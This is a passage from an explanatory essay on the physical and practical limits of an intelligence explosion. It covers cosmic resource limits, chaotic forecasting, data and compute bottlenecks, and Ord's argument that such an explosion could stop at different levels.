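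The last two limits are much higher. One is the most intelligence that any design could get from the available matter and energy. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, so the rest would allow some 37 more doublings of resources. Reaching them would take tens of thousands of years even at the speed of light, and the volume within reach grows only with the cube of time, slower than any exponential. The other is the limit of intelligence itself. A perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments, would still lose a game from a hopeless position, and would struggle to predict chaotic systems. If small errors in a weather forecast double every day, forecasting ten days further ahead requires measurements about 1,000 times as precise, no matter how intelligent the forecaster is.

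The order in which these limits apply isn't fixed, and a system that reached one might find a way round it. Reversible computing, for example, would avoid Landauer's minimum. On present evidence, the starting system and its data seem most likely to be the first obstacles. AI improves fastest where a program can check the answers, and METR found it weakest at work that needs judgement, for which good training data are scarce. If AI overcame that weakness, software could improve quickly on existing chips until it ran short of computing power for experiments. Further growth would then depend on building factories and power stations and attracting investment, which take years. The limits of silicon would probably matter only after that, and Lloyd's limits would still be dozens of doublings away.

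An intelligence explosion could therefore stop far below the limits of intelligence and still leave machines well above human ability. Ord warns against assuming that an explosion must produce a perfect reasoner, or that every explosion would end at the same level. Two projects that started with different systems and data could stop at different levels.
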